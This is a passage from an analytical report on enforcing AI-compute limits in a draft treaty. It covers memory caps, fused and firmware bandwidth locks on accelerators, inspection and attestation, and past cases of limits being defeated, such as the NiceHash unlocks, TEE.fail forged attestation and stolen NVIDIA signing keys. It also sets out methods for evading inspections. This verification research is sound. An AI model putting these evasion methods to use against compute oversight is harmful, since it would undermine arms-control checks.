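Training on LPUs alone would be awkward but possible. Gemma's conventional training state is 496 GB, and four linked racks have 512 GB of SRAM, which leaves almost no room for intermediate results. But each tray of 16 LPUs also has two helper chips with up to 256 GB of ordinary memory each. That gives a rack as much as 8.2 TB, 64 times its SRAM, so two racks could store the 16 TB training state of a trillion-weight model. Each LPU reaches this memory through a 100 Gb/s link, and moving the whole state over the two racks' links would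 take at least 2.5 seconds.

An operator would probably have to write its own training software and accept low efficiency, so the design makes training uneconomic but not impossible. Future versions may be easier to use for training, because Patel and colleagues expect a later LPU to have DRAM, a denser kind of memory, stacked directly on the chip.

NVIDIA's original Rubin CPX was a prefill chip with GDDR7, the kind of memory found on gaming cards. Its memory bandwidth was about 2 TB/s, against 20.5 TB/s for the Rubin GPU as then planned, according to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*. The Decoder reported an estimate that the CPX would cost about a quarter as much to make as the flagship GPU, partly because it also lacked NVLink.

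Slow memory suits prefill because the chip reads the whole prompt at once and reuses each weight for many tokens. Training's forward pass works the same way, so the slow memory would have been less of an obstacle to training than the lack of NVLink. A planned rack of 144 CPX chips would have had 18.4 TB of memory, enough for the training state of a trillion-weight model.

NVIDIA dropped the CPX after the Groq deal, but the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reports that the company has revived the project with a different design. According to 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, the new chip has HBM, computing performance close to Rubin's, and NVLink between the eight chips in a tray. A tray would have 1.34 TB of memory, enough to train 84 billion weights at 16 bytes each. If Kuo is right, the revised CPX will be a fairly capable training chip.

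Commercial pressures explain at least part of the change. Chu and colleagues had noted in February 2026 that rising prices for conventional memory were removing much of GDDR7's cost advantage. An agreement that relied on a product's memory design would need the manufacturer to commit to that design regardless of prices.

Huawei announced two versions of its Ascend 950 in September 2025, both built around the same processor. The 950PR, for prefill and recommendation systems, has 128 GB of memory at 1.6 TB/s. The 950DT has 144 GB at 4 TB/s, and Huawei markets it for both decode (writing answers) and training. Banning the DT would remove the version better suited to decode, but holding the same training state would take only 13 more PRs than DTs. The PR's slower memory might slow training but would not prevent it.

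### Adding memory afterwards

HBM is the hardest kind of memory to add. The stacks connect to the processor through thousands of tiny contacts inside a sealed package, so adding a stack would require an advanced packaging plant and a processor with an unused connection for it. A government with its own chip industry might manage this for a few chips, but a whole data centre would be slow and expensive to modify. Switching on memory that is already in the package but disabled could be much easier.

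Memory soldered onto a circuit board is easier to change than HBM, which sits inside the processor's package. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card comes with 24 GB, but workshops in China have sold versions with 48 GB. They move the processor to a new board with memory chips on both sides and load modified firmware. The original CPX, with its memory outside the package, would have been more vulnerable to this kind of upgrade. The processor's memory controller still limits the total memory, and the firmware has to recognise the added chips.

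Socketed memory can be replaced without soldering. The CPUs in a Rubin rack take removable modules of 128 or 192 GB, eight per CPU. An operator could add 18 TB to the rack by replacing the smaller modules with the larger ones, which is nearly as much as the rack's total HBM. Drives are even easier to swap.

### How inspectors could confirm capacity

An inspector can fill a chip's memory with random data and ask for all of it back. Random data does not compress, so a correct answer proves the machine has stored that much somewhere. Timing the read helps show where, because reading 288 GB takes 15 milliseconds from Rubin's HBM but at least 160 milliseconds over the 1.8 TB/s link to an ordinary processor. The inspector would need a trustworthy way to time the read inside the machine, because sending the data out would take far longer.

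Like the speed tests for arithmetic circuits, this test cannot rule out hidden hardware. It proves that a machine has at least a certain amount of memory, but verifying a cap requires proof that it has no more than the permitted amount. Proofs that an operator has erased a machine's memory have the same problem, because the machine could have hidden memory.

Inspectors have to examine the hardware to establish its maximum memory capacity. They can open trays, count modules and drives, and compare the markings on soldered chips with the manufacturer's records. For HBM, X-rays can show how many stacks a package contains, but inspectors also need to know the number of layers in each. Rubin has eight 36 GB stacks, for a total of 288 GB, and each stack can consist of 12 layers of 3 GB. With 16 such layers per stack, the total would be 384 GB. Stacks with 12 and 16 layers can have the same outer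 height, so inspectors would need detailed imaging or would have to cut open random samples.

Inspectors could also use supply records to compare the number of accelerators built with HBM deliveries from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make most of the world's HBM. This would work less well for Huawei, which says it uses memory of its own design in the Ascend 950. If seals kept anyone from replacing the chips, inspectors would need to examine HBM packages thoroughly only once. They would have to recheck modules and drives much more often, because a technician can change those in minutes.

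## How secure is a limit fused into the chip?

A fused limit is harder to undo than a limit held in firmware or in the network's layout, because an operator would have to alter or replace the chips. It can still fail without anyone tampering with it if the manufacturer sets it too high or leaves one fast path open. For example, in 2022 and 2023 NVIDIA slowed the links on two chips, the A800 and H800, so it could sell them in China under a US export rule. DeepSeek then trained a leading model on 2,048 H800s.

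### Three ways to build in a limit

A chip's fast links depend on transceivers, circuits along its edge that turn data into electrical signals strong enough to travel down a wire. A manufacturer can leave the transceivers out, disable them with fuses, or leave them unconnected when it packages the chip.

If the design has no transceivers, the operator cannot add them to a finished chip and would have to manufacture a different one. The operator could try to misuse a remaining connection, such as the memory interface, and the same method might work on every chip of that design. The manufacturer bears most of the cost, because a separate design needs its own masks, the stencils that print the circuits. Some accelerators combine several pieces of silicon in one package, and if the transceivers are on their own piece, only that piece has to change.

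A fuse is a microscopic link that stores a single bit. The manufacturer breaks it with a pulse of current, usually during final testing. When the chip starts up, other circuits read the bit and keep the transceivers switched off. The transceivers are still there and may work perfectly, so the limit's security depends on everything between the fuse and the transceivers.

A specialist laboratory could remove the limit by opening the package and altering a few connections on the silicon, but it would have to work on one chip at a time and would ruin some chips. An attacker might also disturb the chip during start-up so that it misreads the fuse, but this would take extra hardware on every board. A factory test mode that makes the chip ignore its fuses would be a much worse weakness, because anyone who learned how to enter it could unlock thousands of chips with software. In 2009, owners of some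 three-core AMD processors found that a motherboard setting switched on a fourth core that AMD had disabled.

If the manufacturer leaves out the wires between the transceivers and the package's outside contacts, the operator would have to move the processor and its memory stacks into a new package to connect the transceivers. That requires an advanced packaging plant. If the wires stop at the circuit board instead, the operator needs only a new board.

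| Method | What reversal requires | Could it reach thousands of chips? |
|---|---|---|
| No transceivers | A different chip | Only by replacing them all |
| Fuses, no override | Laboratory work on each chip, or added hardware on each board | Slowly in a laboratory, faster with added hardware |
| Fuses, with an override | Knowledge of the override, perhaps a stolen key | Yes, quickly |
| Unconnected in the package | Repackaging each chip | Yes, with a dedicated plant and many losses |

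A manufacturer could use fuses and also leave the transceivers unconnected, so that an operator would have to defeat both.

Converting one chip could weaken the limit on its whole pod, because the chips in a pod share fast links. If one chip in a 72-chip rack regained a 50 GB/s connection to the outside, the other 71 could send their data through it, and DeepSeek-R1's gradient could leave the rack in 27 seconds. A data centre with 100,000 chips has about 1,400 such racks, so a laboratory that converted two chips a day could give every rack an outside connection in two years.

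All of this assumes that the manufacturer is honest. A government that controls the chipmaker could order a secret override or have some chips shipped with their fuses intact. An American inspector has less reason to worry about this with NVIDIA chips in China than a Chinese inspector has with NVIDIA chips in the United States. The reverse is true for Huawei chips.

### The A800 and the H800

The October 2022 export rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2022), required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met two conditions. The first was a total transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s across all inputs and outputs, counting both directions but excluding links to volatile memory. The second was a score of at least 4,800, found by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. A chip doing 600 trillion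 8-bit operations per second would score exactly 4,800.

The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the transfer rate, so slowing a chip with a setting that someone could later change would not have exempted it. But regulators took each chip's speed from the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. Relying on the manufacturer's figure is reasonable when a company is selling a product under its own country's law, but not in a treaty between rivals.

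To meet US export rules, NVIDIA slowed the links between its chips but kept the chips' main arithmetic speed. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* reports a distributor's specification that lists the A800's link speed as 400 GB/s, compared with 600 GB/s for the A100. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* quotes NVIDIA's spokesperson as saying the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the export limit.

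For the H800, Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* repeated an early Reuters figure of about 300 GB/s. DeepSeek later gave 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100. NVIDIA declined to disclose the exact differences between the two chips. NVIDIA's description of the A800 is consistent with fuses but does not establish which method it used.

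The table compares the H800's connections with the proposed caps on traffic between pods.

| Connection or limit | GB/s per chip, both directions |
|---|---|
| H100's NVLink | 900 |
| Export threshold of 2022, all paths together | 600 |
| H800's NVLink | 400 |
| H800's link to its host computer | 128 |
| Network adapter for each H800 in DeepSeek's cluster | 100 |
| Lucid Computing's cap, the loosest of the five | 0.0035 |

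NVLink and the host link together give the H800 528 GB/s, which is under the threshold but about 150,000 times Lucid's cap.

DeepSeek trained the model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months. Its engineers avoided tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several chips and would have put heavy traffic on the slowed NVLink connections. They also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units in each GPU for moving data. DeepSeek did not repeat the run on H100s, so nobody knows how much time the slower links added.

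DeepSeek's training run shows that a skilled developer can train a leading model with 400 GB/s between the chips in a server. DeepSeek had no need to break NVIDIA's limit, so the run is not evidence that anyone did. It is also little evidence about a much lower limit, because traffic between DeepSeek's servers went through network adapters that NVIDIA had not slowed. Each server had eight H800s and eight adapters, which was enough to send a complete gradient in 3.4 seconds. Sending it under a 10 MB/s cap would take 37 hours.

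The US government dropped the bandwidth threshold more than a year before DeepSeek released V3. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, announced the change in October 2023 in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, citing public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the old rule's effect on national security. The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), adds that some chips outside the old controls could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

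Under the new rule, "total processing performance" (TPP) of 4,800 was enough to restrict a data-centre chip, whatever its links. The H800, with a TPP of about 15,800, was far over the line. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also fell under the tightest controls if it packed enough performance into each square millimetre, which stopped buyers from simply combining many smaller chips. (In one reply to a commenter, the bureau wrote that it was keeping the transfer-rate parameter, but the new thresholds do not include one.)

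Since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has considered exports to China case by case, under certain conditions, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. NVIDIA's H200 qualifies, although its NVLink runs at 900 GB/s, more than twice the H800's speed. A further rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another arms-embargoed country. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives a threshold of 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H200s.

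### Every path off the chip

A fused limit for an inference-only cluster would have to be far lower than the export threshold and cover the link to the host computer. Even if NVIDIA had removed NVLink from the H800, each chip could still have sent 64 GB/s to its host, which could have passed the data to a network adapter. Fusing the limit into the adapter would not help much, because the operator could replace the adapter with an ordinary one.

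The limit would also have to cover test and management connections. The export rule's exception for volatile memory would be dangerous in a treaty, because two accelerators attached to the same memory can exchange gradients through it.

A slow host link also slows model loading, and if the chip lacks the circuit for a faster link, nobody can enable one temporarily. The manufacturer could instead build a host link that receives quickly but sends slowly, though updated weights could also enter through the fast receiving side.

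The links inside the pod are a harder problem. They must stay fast, but a transceiver works the same way whether its cable leads to the next tray or the next building. Giving each chip only a few links would not keep the group small. Google connects each TPU directly to only a few neighbours and still joins thousands of them into one system.

A single moderate ceiling on all of a chip's links would not work either. Suppose four chips serve DeepSeek-R1, each holding a quarter of the layers, and together they process 40,000 tokens per second, the rate in the fastest benchmarks. For each token, a chip passes on 7,168 values of two bytes:

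40,000 × 7,168 × 2 bytes ≈ 573 MB/s

Dividing a model this way takes little bandwidth, so most serving systems would need more. But if every chip in a 72-chip rack could send 573 MB/s out of the rack, the rack could send 41 GB/s. Sending DeepSeek-R1's gradient would then take 33 seconds. If each training step otherwise took ten seconds, ordinary training would take only about four times as long, and low-communication training would hardly slow down.

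One solution is to limit each pod to a single package. Pieces of silicon in the same package can communicate through signals that travel only a few millimetres and are too weak to drive a cable. The manufacturer could keep those links fast and leave out all longer-range links. The operator could then serve only models that fit in one package. DeepSeek-R1 would not fit in a Rubin GPU, which has 288 GB of memory, because its weights take up 336 GB even at 4 bits each.

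Another solution is to pair the chips at the factory. The manufacturer could give the 72 chips of a pod a shared secret key, stored in fuses, and build them to exchange data only with chips that hold it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes encrypted connections between components as a possible way to limit how many accelerators can work together. It warns that such mechanisms would have to suit many network layouts and resist physical attack, possibly by states. Repairs would also be awkward because a replacement chip would not have the pod's key, so the operator would need matching spares from the start.

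Pairing would allow much larger models than a single package would. Its security would depend on the key and the circuits that check it. Leaving out long-distance links is safer but much more restrictive.

### The cost of a permanent ceiling

The parties could not lower a fused limit on chips already sold when training methods improve. If developers cut the traffic that low-communication training needs by another factor of ten, most of the slowdown from a 10 MB/s limit would disappear.

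A manufacturer could include spare fuses that reduce the speed in steps. Blowing more of them would only tighten the limit, so the operator could not use them to cheat. But the manufacturer would have to plan the steps in advance, and each chip would need a way to accept a command to blow them after it left the factory. An attacker who could send that command could permanently damage a data centre's ability to serve models.

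The parties could not raise a fused bandwidth limit if inference later needed more. A cautious manufacturer would therefore set the limit high, which would make training easier.

A permanent limit would also give the other parties much more warning than a topology limit if a country left the draft treaty. The country would have to convert or replace its chips, which would have no fast external links, before it could train large models across them.

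### How inspectors could confirm the limit

A chip could send a signed report of its fuse settings, but a chip with a secret override could send the same report. Inspectors would also need physical evidence, and how much they can get depends on how the manufacturer set the limit.

Electrical tests work best for unconnected transceivers. An inspector can send a pulse into one of the package's contacts and time the echo, which shows roughly where the wire ends. This leaves the chip intact, although the inspector may have to remove it from its board. Trying to start a disabled link is less informative, because a failure might only mean that the operator had temporarily switched the transceiver off.

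X-ray images can show the wiring inside a package and any extra pieces of silicon, so they can help confirm that the manufacturer left certain contacts unconnected. Metal lids and stacked memory make the images harder to read, and ordinary X-ray equipment cannot resolve a fuse on a modern chip. Even a perfect image of a broken fuse would not show whether another circuit could override it.

To examine the silicon itself, a laboratory has to take the chip apart under an electron microscope, as it would to look for hidden arithmetic circuits. Confirming that transceivers are missing is easier than confirming that they are fused off. Transceivers are large compared with ordinary logic and normally sit near the contacts they serve, so examiners can concentrate on a small part of the chip. To verify that a transceiver is fused off, they would have to use the manufacturer's design files to trace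 the circuits that read the fuse and rule out every bypass. Leaving the transceivers out is thus the most secure method and the easiest to verify by examining silicon.

The inspector should choose the chips to destroy at random from working racks, because an operator could prepare compliant samples. Since one converted chip per rack would be enough to open every pod, the sample would have to be large enough to detect a conversion rate of one chip in 72. That means destroying hundreds of expensive accelerators. Non-destructive tests could cover many more chips.

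Inspectors could reduce this work by watching the factory package the chips and break the fuses. They would then need a reliable way to recognise each chip later, and evidence that nobody had opened it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests that packaging that reveals tampering could be enough where inspectors visit occasionally. Ansari also argues for detecting tampering rather than trying to make hardware impossible to break into, and compares this approach with nuclear safeguards. Such packaging could expose attacks that begin by opening it, but not an override that the operator triggers with software, so examiners would still have to study the chip's design.

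### How soon such chips could be in use

A chipmaker can slow a chip's existing links very quickly. In August 2022 the US government ordered NVIDIA to stop selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. NVIDIA told Reuters that the A800, a replacement with slower links, went into production in the third quarter, which was within about two months of the order.

A limit that covers every path and pairs the chips of a pod would take much longer. CNAS estimates that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to harden on-chip mechanisms against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate of another four years before enough such chips are in use. Both figures are for more complicated devices that can check licences or measure computation, so they are only a rough guide to paired chips. Leaving out transceivers should be faster, because it removes circuits instead of adding ones that must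 withstand attack. The manufacturer would still have to change the design, make new masks and spend months producing and testing the chips.

A fused limit does not affect chips already installed. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity doubles every year and every new chip carries the limit from a certain date. Two years later, the old chips would still provide a quarter of all capacity if they were all kept running, and a cheating operator would choose them for training. The parties to an agreement would have to retire those chips or control them through firmware or cabling.

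## How secure is a limit held in firmware?

A limit held in firmware is only as secure as the key that authorises new firmware. Whoever holds that key can lift the limit on thousands of chips in little more than the time it takes to restart them. An operator without the key has to find a flaw in the chip's checks. Outsiders needed about 15 months to defeat most of NVIDIA's best-known lock of this kind, and NVIDIA itself undid the first version within weeks. However, the parties can tighten a firmware limit later and add it to some chips already in service.

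### How a firmware lock works

A device's firmware is usually stored in a flash chip, a memory chip on the circuit board that keeps its contents without power. Flash chips are easy to rewrite, so the device needs a way to reject firmware that doesn't come from the manufacturer.

It does this with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The manufacturer uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to compute a signature for each firmware version. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, which becomes invalid if even one bit of the firmware changes.

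When the device is switched on, a tiny program built into the silicon runs first. It reads the firmware from the flash chip and checks the signature against a key whose fingerprint the manufacturer has burned into fuses. If the signature is wrong, the device does not run the firmware. Otherwise, each piece of firmware checks the next before starting it. Engineers call this sequence secure boot.

Firmware signatures don't expire, so an operator could reinstall an old version to bring back a bug that a newer version fixed. To prevent this, the device stores a minimum version number that can only go up. If version 7 has a bug that lets an operator bypass the limit and version 8 fixes it, raising the minimum to 8 makes the device reject version 7.

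The limit is a rule in the firmware, such as "send no more than 10 MB/s to any chip that is not on this list". The firmware can accept a new number or list if it arrives in a message signed with a second key. Different people can hold the two keys, but the holder of the first key can always issue firmware that ignores the second.

NVIDIA's H100 already has much of what a firmware limit needs. Ansari describes keys fused into the chip at manufacture, a start-up check that the firmware is signed, and the ability to send signed reports. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) also lists protection against reverting to older firmware, but considers these features probably too weak against someone with physical access to the chip. The limit on outside links does not yet exist, according to Ansari.

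### The Fixed Set and later designs

The main design for such a limit is "Fixed Set", which Kulp and colleagues proposed in a 2024 RAND report. The manufacturer assembles a pod and authorises each chip to use fast links only with the other chips in that pod. O'Gara and colleagues add that chips should test for changed firmware or extra chips in the pod, and stop working if they detect either.

In a simple version, chip A sends chip B a random number. Chip B signs the number with a private key that no other chip has. Chip A checks the signature and looks for B on its list of approved partners. If B is on the list, the link runs at full speed, and otherwise it stays slow or shuts down.

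An operator might let this exchange finish and then divert the link to another chip. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest encrypting everything that leaves an accelerator and giving the decryption keys only to approved partners. The H100 has circuits to encrypt traffic to its host computer but not traffic over NVLink. NVIDIA added NVLink encryption to newer chips. A weaker alternative is to repeat the random-number test at unpredictable times.

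A list in firmware makes repairs easier than a secret fused into every chip of a pod, because a signed message can add a replacement chip to the list. But if 5 per cent of chips fail each year, a data centre with 100,000 of them needs about 14 such messages a day. Using the second key that often would make it harder to protect. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an unsolved problem.

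They also describe an adjustable cap that doesn't need a fixed pod. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and a maximum number of partners, which only a trusted authority can change. CNAS calls the general idea "bandwidth bottlenecking" and wants the exporter to be able to update the settings, so that it can adjust the policy as developers change how they train models. Updatable settings would let the parties lower an interconnect cap from 10 MB/s to 1 MB/s without replacing any hardware.

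The size of a bandwidth limit matters as much as how securely firmware enforces it. According to Ansari, one version of the Fixed Set, which goes back to a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, would allow just under 1 GB/s outside the pod. The pod could then send out DeepSeek-R1's 1.342 TB gradient in about 22 minutes if the limit applied to the whole pod, or in 19 seconds if it applied to each of 72 chips. Even the stricter reading allows eight times as much bandwidth as Lucid Computing's cap, so a perfectly enforced limit would barely slow low-communication training.

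Choosing which device should apply the rule is also difficult. O'Gara and colleagues note that network adapters and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, and that a server's processor may not have information about the layout of the whole cluster. The accelerator is the safest place to apply the rule because all training traffic starts there, but it would also have to restrict traffic to its own host computer, as a fused limit must.

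*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious design, known as FlexHEG. As Ansari explains, a separate "guarantee processor" shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors every instruction and data transfer. The parties could change its rules with signed updates. If someone broke into the enclosure, it would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip.

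This would solve the problem of the host computer, because all traffic would have to pass through the guarantee processor. But it would need new hardware, and avoiding that is one of the main attractions of a firmware limit. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the extra processor would slow the chip down.

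### How an inspector confirms the firmware

Attestation is the standard way to check which firmware a device has loaded. The inspector sends the device a fresh random number. The device computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each piece of firmware it loaded at start-up. It puts the hashes, its current settings and the random number into a report, which it signs with its own private key. A certificate signed by the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine device. The inspector checks both signatures and compares the hashes with those of the firmware version the parties have agreed on.

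The random number stops the operator from replaying an old report, but not from passing the question to a different machine. An operator could declare 72 compliant chips, keep them in a back room to answer questions, and train on 72 others that it never declared. The inspector therefore has to connect each answer to a particular chip in a particular slot.

The hashes also describe only what the device loaded when it started. An operator who exploits a firmware bug while the device is running may be able to change how it behaves without changing the hashes it reports. Regular restarts would undo some of these changes, but the operator could make them again.

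A matching hash is useful only if the agreed version enforces the limit. To check that it does, experts from both sides would have to read the source code, compile it separately and confirm that the result is identical to the manufacturer's file. Manufacturers guard this code closely, and the experts would have to repeat the review for every update. If five kinds of device each received four updates a year, that would mean 20 reviews a year, and a delayed review could leave a known security hole open. Ansari notes that the FlexHEG proposal recommends open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra for the guarantee processor, which would let anyone examine the part that checks everything else.

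An inspector who does not trust the device's report of its firmware can read the flash chip directly. The inspector switches the machine off, connects a reader to the chip's contacts, copies its contents and compares the copy with the agreed version. This check does not rely on the device's software or signing key.

Direct reading can also miss altered firmware. Some devices keep firmware in memory inside the main chip, which a reader cannot access. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, the driver loads part of the firmware from the host computer's disk at each start, so the inspector would have to check that file too. An operator could also install a counterfeit flash chip that stores two versions of the firmware and returns only the permitted one when inspectors read it. Inspectors could counter this by removing a few flash chips for laboratory examination, or by replacing them with chips from a stock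 that both sides had checked.

### Every device that can open a path

A firmware limit involves more than the accelerators. The table lists the main devices in a rack and what altered firmware in each could do.

| Device | What altered firmware could do |
|---|---|
| Accelerator | Accept fast links from chips outside the pod |
| Network adapter | Raise a port's speed, or switch on a port that should be off |
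| Switch | Ignore the speed settings that an inspector sees |
| Host processor | Load different firmware into the accelerators and adapters |
| Management controller | Install firmware on other devices, and change it back before an inspection |

Administrators can use the management controller on each tray to update and restart the other devices, even when the tray's main processors are off. If an inspector checks every accelerator but overlooks these controllers, the operator can still use them to swap firmware remotely.

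A GB200 rack has 72 accelerators, 36 host processors, 72 backend adapters, 18 NVLink switch chips and at least 18 management controllers. That makes at least 216 devices, not counting frontend adapters or drives. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators would have about 300,000 of these devices.

If one device doesn't report, the reports from all the others can be worthless. Suppose 215 devices in a rack send perfect reports, but the operator has not declared a network card with one 400 Gb/s port. If an accelerator will exchange data with that card, directly or through the host, the rack has a 50 GB/s link to the outside. The 27 GB compressed update for a trillion-weight model could cross that link in about half a second. As with a fused limit, the operator therefore needs to alter only a few devices, even if tampering with each one is expensive.

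Asking devices for reports cannot reveal a device that nobody has listed. NVIDIA's management software can show an operator a detailed map of its cluster, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that the software would be reliable against an operator who wanted to deceive it. It would be better for each device's signed report to identify everything connected to it. The inspector could then combine the reports and look for connected devices missing from the inventory. People would still have to open trays and count the devices, because a simple device might not have an identity to report.

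Reading every flash chip would take too long, so inspectors would read a random sample. If one altered device is enough to open a rack, and the operator has altered one in every rack, about 650 readings give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered device. At five minutes each, that is 54 hours of work. If the operator opened only 100 racks, the same chance of detection would require about 9,000 readings, or 750 hours. At the speed Covenant-72B's participants achieved, the 7,200 accelerators in those 100 racks could in about three days perform 10^24 operations, the threshold for the draft treaty's ban.

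### Locks that makers and owners have undone

NVIDIA's mining limiter is the best-documented case. In February 2021, when people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up gaming cards, NVIDIA released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved its mining speed. The company's head of communications said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

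NVIDIA removed the limit by accident the following month. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* reported that a test version of the driver contained code meant for internal development, which switched the limiter off in some configurations. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but copies had already spread. Ryan Smith explained in the comments on AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (2021) that every earlier driver for the card had included the limit. One faulty release was enough to give owners an unlocked driver they could keep indefinitely.

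NVIDIA put a revised limiter on most of its other cards in the same series that summer. By August the mining company NiceHash had software that reached 70 per cent of full speed. In May 2022 it announced that its software reached 100 per cent on all but two of the limited models. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* cites an independent test in which one card's speed rose from 85–88 million to 117 million calculations per second. The two exceptions, which had a third version of the limiter that NVIDIA had introduced that year, reached 90 per cent later in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

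| Version of the limiter | Who undid it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| First (February 2021) | NVIDIA, by mistake | The next month |
| Second (summer 2021) | NiceHash | 70% by August, 100% in about a year |
| Third (early 2022) | NiceHash and others | 90% within about five months |

The mining limiter is an imperfect comparison for an interconnect limit because it had to recognise one kind of calculation and slow it down without slowing games, which is harder than holding a port at a fixed speed. NiceHash's program also ran with NVIDIA's normal driver, so its success is not evidence that anyone broke the signature check. The first failure is more worrying for an agreement, because a manufacturer's internal test software could undo a port limit just as easily. Data-centre operators under a treaty would also have far more money and skill than cryptocurrency miners.

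A closer parallel is a restriction on direct data transfer between GPUs, the kind of function that an interconnect limit would restrict. In *DDP training on RTX 4090 (ADA, cu118)*, on a programming forum, a user quotes NVIDIA's engineers as saying that the RTX 4090 does not support such transfers. In *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs*, on NVIDIA's own forum, another user says the company removed the capability from that generation and that a modified driver restores it. Both claims come from users. NVIDIA has reportedly gone further with the RTX 5090D, a card for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* relays a leak that the card's software prevents it from working with a second GPU.

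Makers of network equipment also sell hardware that is faster than its software allows. One switch from Extreme Networks has twelve ports of 100 Gb/s, but the basic version enables only four, and customers pay for licences to use the other eight. Those eight ports could carry DeepSeek-R1's gradient in 13 seconds. A manual for a switch from Mellanox, now part of NVIDIA, lists a higher link speed of 56 Gb/s as a paid option. Mellanox also sold versions of its older ConnectX-3 network adapter at different speeds, and hobbyists have long reported that a change of firmware alone raised the Ethernet speed of a cheaper version from 10 to 40 Gb/s.

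The hobbyists' reports concern old cards, made when firmware checks were weaker, so they are poor evidence about current adapters. Paid licences are more relevant because they show that manufacturers can already raise a port's speed after sale. An inspector therefore cannot treat a port's present speed as its maximum.

### Forged reports and faulty checks

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the hardware that produces attestation reports. It targets the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes a device that sits on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls the attack cheap and simple, and says it takes three minutes once the attacker also controls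 the operating system. The equipment cost about $1,000, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk.

The researchers used this equipment on machines with all current security updates and extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report that passes every check. The attack works against the newest protections from Intel and AMD. According to SecurityWeek, two similar attacks published shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory.

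The attack also affects NVIDIA's GPUs, because their confidential-computing system relies on the processor's TEE as the starting point for trust. The researchers ran GPU work outside the protected environment and still passed attestation, without extracting a key from the GPU. An inspector who received the GPU's signed report on a separate, trusted computer would avoid this weakness, although the operator could still try to attack the GPU's key.

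Intel and AMD published advisories, but neither company designs its products to stop physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable when the machine belongs to a cloud company with guards and a reputation to protect. Under an interconnect limit, however, the operator whom the inspector is trying to check has physical access to the machine.

The start-up check can be faulty too. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD processors used an unsuitable hash function to check the signature on microcode, the lowest level of a processor's software. An attacker with administrator access could load altered microcode that the processor accepted as genuine. AMD could fix this with an update, but a similar mistake in code built into the silicon would last as long as the chip.

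Ansari lists a series of earlier attacks on Intel's first widely used TEE, so the 2025 discoveries continue a pattern. Anyone drafting an agreement should assume that researchers or intelligence agencies will find more attacks. Attestation is still useful for routine checks, because it covers every listed device within minutes and catches mistakes and careless cheating. Against a government that owns the building, inspectors would also need flash readings and physical checks for extra hardware.

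### Who holds the keys

In October 2022, NVIDIA reportedly removed the mining limiter. TechPowerUp wrote that a new driver doubled one owner's mining speed and that the release notes did not mention the change. Digital Trends cited similar accounts from other users. By then mining had become much less profitable and NVIDIA had old stock to sell. NVIDIA had every right to change its own product, but the episode shows that whoever holds the keys to a firmware limit can remove it without announcing the change.

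Between rival states, this same power could determine whether a firmware limit is acceptable at all. A government that controls the chipmaker could decide to cheat years after the chips left the factory, by ordering the company to sign a version without the limit, whereas it would have to plan to cheat on a fused limit before they left. An inspector could not rely on attestation reports to reveal the new version's hash, because the manufacturer also issues the certificates that make those reports believable and so could help to produce false ones.

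Who holds the keys also determines how much warning the other parties get if a country leaves the agreement, so the same rule could delay two countries by very different amounts. The United States could unlock NVIDIA chips on its territory within days. China could quickly unlock its Huawei chips, but would first have to break the lock on any NVIDIA chips it owned.

Even an honest manufacturer can have a key stolen. In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole NVIDIA data that included two code-signing certificates, and demanded that the company remove the mining limiter. Other criminals used the certificates to sign malicious software. In 2023 another group published keys stolen from the computer maker MSI, some of which protected the start-up check on its machines. If a chip trusts only one key and has that key's fingerprint in its fuses, the manufacturer cannot replace the key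 after a theft, so chips need to be built with the fingerprints of spare keys as well.

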